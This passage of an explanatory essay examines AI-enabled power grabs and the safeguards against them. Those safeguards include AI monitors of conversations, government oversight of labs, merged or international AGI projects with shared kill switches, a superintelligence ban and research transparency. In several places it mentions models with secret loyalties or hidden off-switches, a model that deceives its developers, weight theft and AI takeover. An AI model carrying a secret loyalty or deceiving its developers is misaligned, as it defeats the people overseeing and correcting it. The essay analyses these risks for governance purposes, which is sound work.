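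A company can also share a model widely and watch for misuse. Barak argues that a spy may as well try if the only risk is a refusal, but the risk of exposure may deter them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting forbidden help, a spy who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt also has a 5% chance of exposing the operation, the chance of succeeding before exposure falls to about 16%.

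But the company then has to examine everyone's conversations, and a government could order it to look for dissidents as well as spies. Barak proposes letting only AI monitors see the conversations, with strict rules on what they may report and how long the company may keep the data. This would protect users from curious employees, but anyone who could rewrite the rules could still turn the monitors against political opponents.

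### Government oversight of AI companies

Someone outside an AI company needs the authority to check it for secret models, and usually only a government can require such checks. But Hadshar warned in her interview with 80,000 Hours that government oversight might reduce the risk of a company seizing power only by increasing the risk that officials do.

The US government's role in AI grew quickly in 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department test powerful models. *Trump wants the government to have early access to powerful AI models* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that President Trump signed an order in June asking companies for a voluntary 30-day preview of their strongest models. The same month, the government imposed its controls on Anthropic's models "with about 90 minutes'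 notice", as the policy analyst Dean Ball put it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the administration was deciding which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models. The report relies on two unnamed people who spoke to CNBC, and the White House calls participation voluntary. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House said in August it would not publish its framework for vetting models before their release.

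Keeping some tests secret makes sense, because a company could train its model to pass a published one. But an official who approves customers could favour loyal companies and turn down a critical newspaper, which would struggle to prove this if it didn't know the criteria. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that policymakers have moved quickly to limit AI companies but have set few clear limits on the government's power to punish them. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control altogether, but without any oversight, company leaders would decide alone what to do with a secret model.

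Dividing the work among institutions would reduce the danger. One agency could test models and another could decide who gets access, using published criteria. Courts could hear appeals, and the legislature could receive the same test results as the president. These steps would slow decisions, which could be dangerous if a model really is about to help someone attack a power grid. An emergency restriction might therefore take effect at once but expire within days unless a court approved it.

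Even searching for secret loyalties could help an abusive government. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that secretly adds an off-switch to its models in case a government uses them to seize power. An auditor who found and removed the switch would weaken a check on the government. But while the switch stayed secret, the public couldn't know what else the company might use it for. An openly declared switch, controlled by several institutions, could provide the same check without requiring anyone to trust the company.

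### The case for a monopoly

Some people would accept concentrated power because competition is dangerous too. A company racing its rivals may neglect safety, while a sole developer could take its time and would be less likely to lose control of its AI. If one country held all the power, it would have no other great power to fight. Fewer groups would also have models that could help them build weapons. 80,000 Hours takes these arguments seriously and is unsure whether concentrated power would raise or lower the other risks from AI overall.

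Most of the benefits would come only after one competitor had won. Until then, the prospect of a single permanent winner would give every competitor a reason to gamble, perhaps by attacking a rival that was about to win. Regulation, treaties and better technical safeguards could reduce the same risks without a monopoly, though nobody has shown that they would be enough.

### One project, and one prize

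A government could try to avoid the contest by merging its companies' work into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this idea for the United States and its allies. A merger would reduce racing among western companies, but China might respond by pooling its own resources and trying harder to steal American models. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead and allow a pause for safety work, or bureaucracy could cancel the gain. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no rivals with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, it would have less reason to sell its best AI to the rest of the world, and it would probably work more closely with the US government.

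Suppose four companies each have an independent 5% chance of falling under a plotter's control. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A single, better-guarded project with a 10% chance is less likely to be captured, but capturing it would leave the plotter with no rivals that have similar models, instead of three.

An international project would divide control among governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for most decisions. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree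 to unlock them. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches.

This protection would be weakest while the model was running, because the computers would need an unlocked copy. A US president who sent troops into the American data centres could take that copy unless another founder used a kill switch in time. Other countries could share in the profits and would receive a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, but they would have little power to enforce that promise. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice.

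Hadshar doubts that people could design such a powerful institution well from scratch. She prefers an international body that hires several competing companies, as Intelsat did to build a global satellite network. That competition would disappear if one company's AI pulled far ahead. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing for power grabs inside a project, but the project's leaders could ignore the plan if they were the ones trying to seize power. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* would instead leave development to companies with shareholders around the world, although Anthropic's public offering shows how little say shareholders can have.

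### Banning superintelligence

Another proposal is to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, until people know how to control it and use it well. As long as nobody builds it, no company or government can monopolise it, so a ban would avoid the choice of which to trust. It would also give safety researchers and lawmakers time to catch up.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. One of its supplements, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, describes a stricter option that would ban all AI research requiring large amounts of computing power. Companies would declare their chips, and inspectors would visit data centres to check.

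Barak thinks governments should consider a verified pause but sees several problems with it. Developers might disguise forbidden training as ordinary use of a model. Inspectors intrusive enough to prevent this would be powerful themselves. A pause could also protect the leading companies from competition, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. A government that secretly violated the pause could gain the lead that the pause was supposed to prevent.

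A ban on superintelligence would help most against a runaway lead and against rule that lasts for centuries. It would do little about surveillance, which already works with much weaker AI, and an obedient robot army might not need superintelligence either.

### Publicity that could start a scramble

People can't prepare for an AI power grab if nobody tells them that one is possible. But Hadshar warns in an article for 80,000 Hours that publicity could give plotters ideas, provoke those who would benefit from concentrated power into fighting the safeguards, or convince rivals that they must act first.

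Suppose two factions would each lose 10 if the other seized power, and a faction that tries to seize power first expects to lose 2, because the attempt might fail. If a faction thinks the other will act with probability p, it expects to lose 10p by waiting, so it acts when p is above 0.2. If alarming reports raise each side's estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.3, both will act even though neither wanted to.

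South Korea offers a little evidence on the effects of publicity. Opposition lawmakers publicly raised the possibility of martial law months before Yoon declared it. He had reportedly discussed it earlier, in March, so they can't have given him the idea, but they didn't deter him either.

Keeping quiet about how AI could be used to seize power is also dangerous, because courts and legislators would be unprepared, while the people best placed to seize power may already have thought of the methods. Hadshar doubts that she could teach the head of an AI company a new technical trick, but she worries more about giving ideas to a head of state whose country has little AI. She recommends keeping public descriptions of attacks abstract and concentrating on safeguards that plotters can't easily misuse. She broadened her own article from AI-enabled coups to extreme power concentration, partly because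 a calmer subject was less likely to divide people along party lines.

### Giving courts and legislators the executive's model

Barak observes that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive. A law could give legislatures, courts and independent auditors the same model that the president's staff use. Suppose a security agency's AI runs two million searches of citizens' data in a month. A committee with ten staff could read only a tiny sample. With the same model, the committee could check every search and pick out those that concerned journalists or opposition politicians. It could also erase its model's memory after each check, so the agency would have less reason to withhold secret files.

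A statute would have to guarantee the right of access, because otherwise the executive could cut off the people checking it. This right would matter even more if the country had merged its AI companies into one project, since the committee could not buy a similar model elsewhere. Announcing that these checks exist would help deter plotters, as long as the government did not reveal which patterns they look for.

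Wider access would also give thieves more opportunities. If five institutions each kept a copy, and each copy had a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. Sending the institutions' questions to one or two well-guarded data centres would be safer. But if the executive ran those centres, it could read a judge's questions or refuse to answer them.

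An operator whom the president can't dismiss would have to run at least one centre. That operator would also have to keep each institution's questions separate and let inspectors confirm that everyone was using the same version of the model. Courts rarely need help with hacking or biology, so the operator could block requests for such help unless two authorised people approved them.

Legislators could abuse the model too, for example by searching secret files for material on their opponents, so members of every party should be able to inspect the record of searches. The policy would be weakest when the president's party controlled the legislature and preferred not to check, though letting a minority of members order a check would help. If the model had a secret loyalty, every institution would receive the same biased advice, so institutions should also have another company's model.

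### Measures that help against several dangers

Inspecting how companies train their models could reveal a secret loyalty, a model that deceives its developers, an unreported lead or a breach of a treaty. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make almost all AI research public, including code and experiments, while keeping the models' weights inside guarded data centres. Information could leave the research centres at about one megabyte a second. At that rate, thieves would need 23 days to send out a model of two trillion bytes, even with the whole connection to themselves. The public would receive a copy of everything that left. Public research would also let outsiders judge whether a regulator was punishing a company for a real danger or for its politics.

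The main drawback is that secret projects elsewhere could use the published research. The plan's very rough estimate is that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak. If researchers worked inside a guarded site and only auditors' reports came out, 47% would leak, mostly through what researchers remembered when they went home. If nobody could leave the site, 14% would leak. The plan's justification for allowing the larger leak is that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects.

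Companies might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them, and they would probably oppose total transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, calls it "a very tall order". Companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The essay predicts a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, which is the kind of work METR does. Such auditors might be too busy, or too friendly with a company, to notice a problem. Inspecting a company's training also wouldn't help if an army retrained the model after delivery, so inspectors would need access to the army's version too.

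Barak's first recommendation is to make AI more trustworthy and easier to control, which would help against accidents, misuse and an AI takeover. But 80,000 Hours points out that people who want power may hesitate to use an AI that could turn on them. Making AI more reliably obedient would remove that deterrent, so developers would also need to make models refuse illegal orders as reliably as they carry out legal ones.
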